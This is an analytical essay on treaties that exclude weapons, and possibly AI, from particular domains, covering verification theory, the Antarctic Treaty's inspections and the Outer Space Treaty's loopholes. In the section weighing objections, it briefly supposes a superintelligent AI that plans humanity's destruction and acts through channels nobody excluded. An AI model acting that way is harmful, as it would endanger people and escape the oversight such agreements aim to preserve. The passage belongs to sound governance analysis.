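# Treaties that keep AI out of particular domains

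## What it means to keep AI out of a domain

A domain exclusion is an agreement that forbids using a technology in a named place or function and leaves it lawful elsewhere. During and after the Cold War, states made several such agreements about weapons, banning some or all of them from Antarctica, outer space, the seabed and some inhabited regions. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) have the same form. They would let companies and governments develop AI but keep it out of a few uses, such as commanding nuclear forces, controlling weapons in orbit, or running a power grid without human supervision.

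Agreements like these count as arms control under the usual definition, which covers limits on where states put weapons and how they use them, as well as how many they have. Arms control agreements are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Vaynman counts about 225 of every kind since 1713, fewer than one a year.

The main alternative is a capability ban, which forbids building or possessing a technology above some level, whatever its use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed draft for AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft measures a model by the arithmetic used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would prohibit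 training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is lower than what was used for systems already public when the draft appeared. Anyone keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, which would weaken a fixed limit over time.

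The ceiling would apply to hospitals and armies alike. It is a general prohibition with exceptions for AI built for a single application, such as driving a car, whereas a domain exclusion generally permits AI and prohibits only a few uses.

The two also differ in how many states must join. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. A rule against AI in nuclear launch decisions could be worth having even if only two nuclear powers signed it.

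### Place, function and system

Negotiators can define a domain by place, by function or by protected system. Place is the simplest, and can mean a continent, the ocean floor or an orbit. An observer who knows the coordinates of a missile or a barracks knows whether it is legal. A boundary by function covers an act, such as authorising a nuclear launch, and has to apply wherever the act happens, whether in a bunker, an aircraft or a submarine. A boundary by protected system covers anything that can operate certain equipment, such as a power grid, including a computer on another continent.

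A boundary defined by place works poorly for AI. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy in minutes and run in one country while sending the results to another. A rule against AI in orbit would not stop a model in a data centre on the ground from controlling a satellite. The software is also not visible from outside. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same type, and that a state could update its software after inspectors leave. Breakout time, meaning how long a party needs to go from compliance to a working forbidden system, was years for a battleship but could be the time it takes to install a file if the software is already written and tested.

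Boundaries by function have at least one encouraging precedent. The international ban on blinding lasers prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines the banned weapons by their purpose and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has worked so far.

Whichever boundary negotiators choose, they have to decide what counts as AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) observes that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compares it to a late nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". The definition in the superintelligence draft, its drafters concede, may be too broad and needs refining so that it does not cover spellcheckers. A boundary by function partly avoids this problem, because the rule can require a human to perform the act without specifying which software is forbidden.

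### Checking, leakage and membership

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. A state can use national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without entering another state's territory. The parties can also allow on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the places the agreement covers.

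A rule can be followed to the letter and still fail through leakage, which happens when the forbidden effect comes about in a way the agreement does not cover. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording allowed. Similarly, an AI treaty might require a human officer to make every launch decision, but the officer could always do what the software recommends.

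Partial membership means that some states that matter have not joined, or have joined with reservations. The number of signatures is a poor measure of this, because a treaty can have 150 members without including the three states that own the weapon.

### Proof of compliance and loss of secrets

Arms races cost all sides money, and a deal to stop one could leave everybody better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom make such deals because of a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the inspection that proves compliance also reveals other things an enemy can use. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because enough inspection would expose any cheating.

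They set this out in a model with two states. One might arm in secret and the other watches. In each period the first state can spend *k* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. A success becomes public at once. If the attempt fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ. Writing *G* for what the first state would gain by being armed rather than punished, *S* for the value that a deal saves both sides, and δ for the weight they put on the future, the first state will keep its word when

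δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the state can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the attempt is detected. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. If national technical means already make τ high enough, the two states can have a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in, and monitoring then has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Beyond the upper limit, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. A deal exists only if the monitoring needed is below that limit. In the model, if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

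The historical cases fit this trade-off between checking compliance and protecting other secrets reasonably well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, since a hull took years to build and spies could see it. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have checked a limit, and Britain did not want inspectors to see how far its stocks had run down (the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister put it). In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a thorough inspection of it would have helped anyone planning to overthrow him. Some inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet negotiators accepted a sensor at a missile plant that could identify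 a banned missile without revealing the details of the others.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases were, but not how often the trade-off, rather than plain hostility, prevented a deal.

How much checking is enough is partly a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected a judgement about how much doubt was tolerable. The treaty signed later that year allowed underground tests and banned those in the air, in space and under water, which outsiders could check. Daley expects a vicious circle if states try to monitor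 the training of advanced AI. Fear of spying leads states to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents cite the doubt to demand more access. This problem does not seem peculiar to training, and could arise just as easily with inspections of a missile command post.

### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, which in their study means a military use from a civilian one. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses share a development path, how states deploy them, and how fast one converts into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring. Integration is how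 widely a technology is spread through a state's armed forces and economy. Monitoring a highly integrated technology does more damage because an inspection would expose more.

They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Usual outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Agreements, with a range of ways to check them | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
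| Low | Low | Mixed; some agreements with intrusive inspection | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| High | High | Agreements that states check from outside or by limited inspection | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Low | High | Almost no agreements | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone". Only one of its five cases, biological weapons, produced a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system. Technologies can also move between rows. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly confidently, and few activities depended on satellites. By the 1980s analysts could no longer make that distinction confidently, many activities depended on satellites, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons had failed. An exclusion that states could have agreed on early may therefore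 be out of reach once the technology is widely used.

They predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, and that efforts to control its military uses will fail even after uncertainty about those uses has faded. This is plausible for AI in general, but there are two reasons to be cautious about applying it to a domain exclusion. First, their data exclude technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. AI resembles these at least as much as it resembles a torpedo, so the prediction goes beyond the cases that support it. Second, they score whole technologies, while a domain exclusion concerns one use. AI may be used throughout an economy and still have only a few possible roles in launching a missile.

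That second point helps less than it might. A missile command post is a small part of a state's forces, so inspecting it would expose little, but that little would be among the most sensitive information the state has. Integration measures how much an inspection would expose, not how sensitive it is. Judging sensitivity requires returning to Coe and Vaynman's question about what other secrets are kept in the same building.

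Vaynman and Volpe suggest avoiding the dead zone by regulating behaviour that others can observe instead of the possession of a capability. But states would then learn of a violation only after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for an autonomous ship that rams another vessel, but the approach is of little use for a nuclear launch.

### When states want a ban and can keep one

The theory so far assumes that states want a deal. Scharre and Lamberth also consider whether they do, sorting the history of arms control by desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the risk of destabilising a crisis. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. States have largely given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible.

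The feasibility of such a treaty depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and verify each other's compliance, and how many of them have to agree. Ability to comply is easy to overlook. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. A software fault that causes a forbidden action could end an agreement in the same way.

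Two of Scharre and Lamberth's findings give some reason to doubt that domain exclusions will hold. First, complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances but not others. The limits on bombing and on submarine warfare both broke down. A domain exclusion is also a partial rule, although it can be absolute within the domain. Second, bans on carrying arms into new places, such as the Moon and Antarctica, succeeded only where the line was clear and crossing it had little military value. These bans may therefore have held mainly because states had little interest in breaking them.

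### The case for and the case against

A domain exclusion is attractive because it asks governments to give up relatively little. Coe and Vaynman remark in a footnote that the interwar powers could have solved their verification problem by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have needed to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but the civilian economy would have had to do without lorries. A ban on AI capabilities would similarly sacrifice civilian uses to make verification easier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean lost benefits, costs to industry and financial markets, and an end to the American lead, and that it would require political will that does not yet exist. A domain exclusion keeps the civilian uses and asks a government to give up only a few applications, which it may have its own reasons to distrust. Lamberth and Scharre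 regard a total ban on military AI as unworkable, but think states could prohibit some applications if the rule were clear and they could verify it. They add that a ban is sometimes easier before armed forces rely on what it prohibits.

One objection is that AI is general-purpose. A government that keeps it out of the launch decision can still use it to interpret radar data, choose targets and draft the options put before a president, and much of the risk might move to those uses. A more basic objection is that the danger may not come from the excluded domain. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system could come out of a commercial data centre and act through channels no one had thought to exclude, in which case keeping AI out of the missile forces would make little difference.

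The strength of this objection depends on which danger is the concern. If it is that unreliable software will be used where a single error could kill millions, excluding the software is about as direct a remedy as there is. If it is the capability itself, exclusion can at best supplement a stronger agreement. A state could consistently support both.

Readers may also reasonably doubt that weapons treaties can teach anything about software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the standard objections: AI has countless uses, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

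### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can go to an old treaty and to a proposal for AI.

1. How clear is the boundary? Two hostile governments looking at the same object or act should be able to agree on which side of the line it falls.
2. How would the others see a breach? It matters whether national technical means are enough, what else inspectors would learn, and whether the warning would come before the breakout was complete.
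3. What gets round the rule? The forbidden effect may come back from outside the boundary, or through a permitted activity inside it.
4. Who stays outside? A few absent states can matter more than a hundred present ones, and for AI the same may be true of companies.
5. How much did the parties want what they gave up? A treaty that has never stood between a state and something it badly wanted is weak evidence that a similar treaty would hold for AI.

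## The Antarctic Treaty

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, closing the continent to military use. It was the first arms control agreement of the Cold War, and it lets inspectors go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while it was resisting foreign inspectors at home, so the treaty is a good case for studying when open access is possible.

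### How twelve states came to agree

In the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlapped. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes a growing possibility of violence between the three countries. Its author led an American inspection in Antarctica in 2020. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but each held that it had grounds to do so later. The countries nearest the continent also feared that someone would use it to launch an attack, test nuclear weapons or dump nuclear waste.

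The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of coordinated research, brought twelve countries to Antarctica as scientific partners. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes how President Eisenhower built on that cooperation to tackle the "problem of Antarctica". The same twelve countries began negotiating in Washington in May 1958 and agreed on a treaty about a year and a half later. It took effect in June 1961.

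Agreement depended on Article IV, which left territorial claims unresolved. No party gave up a claim, or a basis for one, and no party had to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This removed one motive for sending soldiers, since occupying land no longer improved a country's legal position.

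Under the freeze, the seven claimants could no longer keep foreigners out of land they regarded as their own. In return, they got the military and nuclear bans, which according to CSIS they insisted on because they did not want others to threaten them from territory they could not administer.

### What the treaty forbids and permits

The United Nations text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) has only fourteen articles. They apply to the area south of 60 degrees south latitude, including the ice shelves, but Article VI preserves all states' rights on the high seas there.

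Article I reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only" and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It permits military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. Governments wanted this exception because their armed forces had much of the transport that could reach the continent, and they still use it. Boan (2026) reports in *READOUT* that the commander of the US Pacific Fleet visited the service members who support the American science programme at McMurdo Station in February 2026.

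The outer boundary of the exclusion is a line of latitude, which is about as clear as a boundary can be. Inside it, the rule depends on purpose, which is much harder to observe. The presence of a soldier at a research station, for example, is not evidence of a breach.

Article V bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. It does not ban nuclear power for stations or ships.

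Article VII gives certain parties the right to appoint their own nationals as observers. These observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area, station and piece of equipment. They may also inspect ships and aircraft, but only where these load or unload cargo or people, so they cannot inspect a vessel that stays at sea. An inspecting state may inspect as often as it wants, without asking permission or alleging a violation. The article also requires each party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

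The right to inspect belongs to the consultative parties, the states that make decisions under Article IX. They are the twelve original signatories and any later member that shows its interest through "substantial scientific research activity", for example by building a station. A measure takes effect only when all the consultative parties approve it.

The treaty's enforcement is weak. It has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Antarctic Treaty*, no administrative body oversees how states carry it out. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if all the states involved consent. An inspector who found a missile could report it, but governments would decide how to respond.

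### How inspections work

The American inspection of 2020, which CSIS describes in detail, shows the usual procedure. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the names of its inspectors and their agencies, but not their destinations. The team included national security officials as well as specialists in polar operations and the environment. It notified the three stations on its route about 36 hours before reaching the first. This notice is a courtesy, meant to limit disruption and the risk of a transport emergency. New Zealand, which claims the area, was not told about the trip.

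The team visited a South Korean station, an Italian station, the station that China was building on Inexpressible Island, a runway under construction and a protected area. The inspectors had access to every part of the stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, but the inspectors reported no violation of the rules on peaceful use. Much of their report dealt with more ordinary matters. It urged China to complete an environmental evaluation, which China did in October 2021, and to communicate more with its neighbours in case of an emergency.

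Australia carried out its own inspection that season. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* records that four observers visited six stations between 5 January and 2 February. One of them later told the Division that no station had restricted their access anywhere. The governments whose stations were inspected could comment on the report before Australia sent it to all the treaty's members.

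The treaty's secretariat counted 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. The United States has made the most, though counts differ. CSIS gives 17 up to 2020, while *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) describes an inspection in January 2026 as the country's sixteenth. China has made two, in 1990 and 2015, and Russia has made two, both jointly with the United States in 2012.

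These totals are a poor measure of coverage, because one inspection can include a few sites or dozens. Britain's eight inspections reached 138 sites, by far the most of any country and an average of about 17 per inspection. Claimants also tend to inspect the areas they claim. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else, and only two of Britain's inspections went outside its claim.

Some stations have never been inspected. Press and McGee attribute this mainly to the difficulty and expense of getting there. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), France also cited the cost of ships and aircraft, a particular obstacle for countries that have none of their own in the region. Australia thought it sensible to concentrate on larger stations, since many of the uninspected ones are small and open only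 in summer.

Inspection "at any time" therefore means inspection once in several years for many stations. That may be enough to deter anyone from building a missile site, which takes a long time to construct and which nobody could dismantle in 36 hours. It would deter much less if the forbidden item were a computer file.

Parties have complied poorly with the duty to give notice. By the 2023 treaty meeting, only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report for each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any party reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the 2026 meeting, in Hiroshima, adopted a resolution asking governments to "redouble efforts" to use the shared reporting system.

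### Equipment with two uses

Inspectors can recognise a gun, but they have more difficulty telling whether satellite dishes, navigation receivers and telescopes are for military use, because scientists and armed forces use the same ones.

High latitudes are good places for a satellite ground station because satellites in polar orbits pass over them many times a day. A dish that downloads images of sea ice could also download images of a naval base. An inspector can photograph the dish, measure it and ask what it is for, but the data may go to another continent before anyone sorts it into scientific and military uses. The inspector would learn more from logs and decryption keys, if the host handed them over and they were complete. A telescope that can study stars or track satellites poses the same problem, and a record of its movements would be useful evidence of how it was used.

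Navigation reference stations are a harder case. A reference station receives satellite signals at a precisely known position, so its operator can calculate errors in the signals and correct them across the network. The corrections can help both fishing boats and missiles. The operator may have nothing to hide, but inspection could not separate the two uses because the same measurement serves both. Article I forbids "measures of a military nature", a phrase the treaty does not define, so the parties would have to decide whether it covers such a station.

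Most of the current dispute concerns China, which has five stations and has proposed a sixth. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, cites a report that four of the stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. It also cites a 2023 CSIS assessment of the fifth, Qinling, the station on Inexpressible Island that the Americans inspected in 2020. CSIS expected Qinling to have a satellite ground station and thought its position might allow it to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand and data from rockets launched there. These assessments describe what the equipment could do and do not establish that China uses it that way.

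Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the US administration believes China is militarising some bases and keeps undeclared military personnel there. Gray offered no evidence. The treaty allows military personnel as long as their work is peaceful, but failing to declare them would break its rule on advance notice, which most other parties also neglect.

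China says its stations are for science. When its Qinling station opened in February 2024, China's foreign ministry described it as a contribution to human understanding of the Antarctic and a platform for cooperation with other countries. China and Russia also follow the treaty's procedures for some of their plans. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* notes that China has submitted a draft environmental evaluation for its sixth station, and that Russia, which plans to reopen one station and build another with an airfield, regularly updates the other parties on its operations.

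American equipment could raise the same suspicion. Pincus and Wiley (2026), in *The Critical Intersection of Space and the Polar Regions*, warn that American defence depends on satellites and that much of the infrastructure supporting them is in the Arctic and Antarctic. They present this as a weakness that China and Russia are trying to exploit. A Chinese inspector might reasonably ask whether any such equipment in Antarctica is there for purely peaceful purposes.

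In January 2026 the United States made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills of East Antarctica. The State Department said it was checking compliance with the bans on military activity and mining. Muntean, a former State Department adviser on Antarctica, sees the visit as a sign that the US government still finds the treaty useful. The Hiroshima meeting welcomed the inspectors' report. Such visits can rule out barracks and weapons but cannot settle a disagreement about where data goes.

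### Members, outsiders and the mining ban

The treaty had 58 parties in January 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), and 29 of them were consultative, meaning they could vote. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel is a party, though North Korea and Pakistan have no vote. Indonesia, Nigeria and Iran have not joined either.

A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so such a state could build a military base in Antarctica without breaking the treaty. Article X commits the parties to "appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, to prevent anyone from acting against the treaty's purposes. The parties would therefore have to rely on diplomacy and on practical obstacles, which are considerable. The usual routes south start in Argentina, Australia, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa, all consultative parties. An outsider would need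 its own long-range ships and aircraft to supply a base, and the base's neighbours could watch it from the air.

Rivalry among the members has caused more trouble so far. At Hiroshima, the consultative parties could not agree to admit Canada, Belarus or Türkiye to their group. Daily Maverick (2026), a South African newspaper, reports that Ukraine blocked Belarus, while China and Russia blocked Canada. It also reports that, in the separate body that regulates Antarctic fishing, a krill conservation measure lapsed after China and Russia opposed it, and that the highest catch in decades followed. The need for unanimity makes it very hard to repeal the original bans, but also hard to add a rule for technology that nobody foresaw in 1959.

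The parties did make one large addition to the treaty, on mining. They first negotiated a convention that would have regulated it, but the convention failed for lack of consensus, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The Antarctic Treaty*. In 1991 they signed *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force on 14 January 1998.

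The ban has no expiry date, although people often say that it ends in 2048. At present the consultative parties can change it only unanimously. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any one of them can call a review conference, which could adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties, provided the majority included three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment would then need ratification by three-quarters of the consultative parties, including every member of the 1991 group. China, India, Russia and the United States all belong to that group, so each could block it. An amendment that lifted the ban would also have to contain binding rules for mining.

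Any party may give notice of withdrawal from the protocol if the conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment has not entered into force within three years. Withdrawal takes effect two years after notice, so a party could hardly leave by this route before 2053. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, suggests that China, whose main economic interest in the region is now fishing, may turn to minerals after 2048. If extraction ever becomes profitable, states will have a commercial reason to oppose the ban that they have not had so far.

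### What carries over to AI

The treaty could be so open largely because of the place it covered. In 1959 Antarctica had no permanent population, no industry and no armed forces that inspectors might expose. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and revealing secrets hardly arose, because there was so little to reveal. The parties also had no military bases there to give up, and the continent was far from both superpowers.

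American officials hoped the practice of international inspection would spread. Herman Phleger, who led the US negotiators, told the Senate that the treaty would provide "practical experience" of it. The first inspections seem designed to make the practice look routine. New Zealand began in 1963 with two American stations, and the United States visited Soviet ones the next year with instructions to preserve friendly relations. Press and McGee credit the treaty with preparing the way for inspection in later agreements, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

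The dates suggest a more modest influence. The test-ban talks stalled over inspections only four years after the Antarctic Treaty, and the missile treaty came 28 years after it. The same two governments opened their polar stations but kept their military sites closed, which suggests that what inspectors might see mattered more than familiarity with inspection.

A treaty excluding AI from a domain would probably have similar conditions only where AI is not yet in use and the site holds few secrets. A nuclear command post holds too many secrets. Even with full access, inspectors could examine a computer without learning what its owner does with the output, the same problem as with the Antarctic satellite dish. States could more easily copy the practice of inspecting allies as well as rivals and publishing the results, and they could start at civilian sites such as power stations.

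## The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit but gives nobody the right to look inside a satellite. Unlike in Antarctica, both superpowers had secrets to protect in orbit, including their spy satellites.

The UN General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously in late 1966, and the US Senate consented by 88 votes to 0, as Buono recounts in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space diplomacy. It took effect on 10 October 1967. The Secure World Foundation (2026), which works on space security, counts 118 parties. They include all nine nuclear-armed states, so partial membership is not a serious problem. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

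### What Article IV forbids

Article IV has two paragraphs that cover different areas, and the first applies to all of space. Under it, parties may not "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner".

The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which parties may use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, installations and fortifications there, as well as military manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon. As in Antarctica, military personnel may take part in research.

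The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the term is commonly understood to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arthur Goldberg, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the Senate in 1967 that the phrase meant weapons with a nuclear weapon's capacity for annihilation. He added that it "does not relate to a conventional weapon", in testimony reproduced in *WEAPON OF MASS DESTRUCTION* by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

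The treaty does not define where space begins either, but this has mattered little because anything in orbit is clearly in space. The harder problem is that a satellite's legality depends on what is inside it.

### What remains lawful

The treaty permits intercontinental ballistic missiles, which spend much of their flight in space but fall back to Earth without entering orbit. The same nuclear warhead would be illegal in a satellite. There is a military reason for this distinction. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of specialists, where participants argued that a weapon waiting in orbit would shorten warning times and tempt its owner to use it before an enemy destroyed it.

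Conventional weapons in orbit are also lawful. The Soviet Union mounted a cannon on a space station in the 1970s. Article IV would not prohibit the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the American missile shield, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects other states to see them as possible anti-satellite weapons.

Military satellites that carry no weapons are lawful too, and the United States worked hard to keep them lawful. In 1962 President Kennedy instructed officials to argue that military uses of space were peaceful as long as they were not aggressive, a view that makes spy satellites peaceful. Some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association, but the space powers have not behaved as if they agreed.

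### A ban without inspectors

Article XII lets parties to the treaty visit each other's stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided that access is reciprocal and they give reasonable notice. American negotiators had wanted open access, as in the Antarctic Treaty, but Soviet negotiators objected that unarranged visits could be unsafe. *Bombs in orbit?*, a 2018 Space Review article based on archives, reports that the Americans gave way because they thought it would be obvious if a state used safety as a false excuse. Article X lets a state ask to observe another's launches, on terms that both must agree to. Neither article gives access to a satellite in orbit or to its payload before launch.

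The omission of verification was deliberate. When President Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960, he insisted on verification. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes how Kennedy dropped the condition. In 1962 a committee of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies unanimously advised against a ban. The United States had no means of detecting a warhead in orbit, and officials feared that foreign inspectors would expose its spy satellites. The agency that ran those satellites was secret until 1992. Kennedy asked whether the country could instead accept a ban that it would check with national technical means.

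Soviet officials had a similar worry. In September 1963 the diplomat Igor Usachev privately told an American official that Moscow had been "very wary" of demands for inspection. Once the American made clear that there would be no inspections, the Soviet foreign minister publicly proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted a ban in a non-binding resolution that October, and Article IV later reused its language. By 1966 American negotiators had instructions to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

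Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains the lack of inspectors well, but not why two hostile governments thought a ban was safe without them. The Johnson administration argued in a December 1966 paper that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful system would need many weapons and a good deal of supporting activity, which would be very hard to conceal. A memo two months later acknowledged that an adversary could orbit a few nuclear weapons undetected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but said they were "seriously concerned" about the lack of any means to verify it.

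In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state could gain little by cheating on the treaty until its cheating was large enough for others to see. A domain exclusion can work without inspectors when that is true. It would probably not be true of AI in a missile command system, where one installed copy could be the entire violation.

### Fractional orbital bombardment

On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing ceremony in Washington, the Soviet Union successfully tested the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a weapon that seemed designed to come close to breaking the new rule. FOBS would send a warhead of two to three megatons along an orbital path as low as 200 kilometres, whereas an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to between about 1,000 and 1,900 kilometres and then falls. A retrorocket would then slow the warhead so that it fell on its target before completing an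 orbit.

The low path would hide the warhead from radar for longer. The missile could also fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from the south, which Nikita Khrushchev had compared to coming in through the window when expected at the front door. This route would avoid the early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said the tests did not violate the treaty because they had not carried a nuclear warhead, the vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid developing a weapon.

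The first and third reasons fit the text. The second is weaker, because Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon "in orbit" without requiring a complete orbit. Some members of Congress called the system a violation, and State Department officials argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to full orbits. Physics supports this reading, since an object at orbital speed keeps circling until something slows it, which is why the Soviet system needed a retrorocket.

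The State Department lost the argument and later held that even a test with a live warhead would have been lawful, because the treaty was meant to ban weapons stationed more permanently in orbit. The Space Review attributes this reading mainly to the administration's other needs, above all Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Fractional orbital missiles could give the Soviet Union much of what an orbital bomb offered, a strike from an unexpected direction with little warning, and Washington had declared them legal. In 1979 the two governments expressly agreed to ban them in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union had retired the system by 1983. By then, American satellites that could detect a launch in any direction had removed much of the surprise.

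The precedent lasted longer than the weapon. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, Sarmat, with a video of it taking the southern route. The State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not allege a breach of Article IV.

### Cosmos 2553 and the 2024 veto

In February 2022 Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, saying it would test instruments under radiation. Two years later the White House announced that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. In April 2024 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the weapon would be a satellite carrying a nuclear device.

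American officials linked Cosmos 2553 to the programme. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said in May 2024 that no other spacecraft used its orbit and that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025), by the physicist Danagoulian, describes the satellite as allegedly testing components for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. By McNamara's 1967 reasoning, such a test would be lawful because the satellite would carry no warhead and the treaty permits development.

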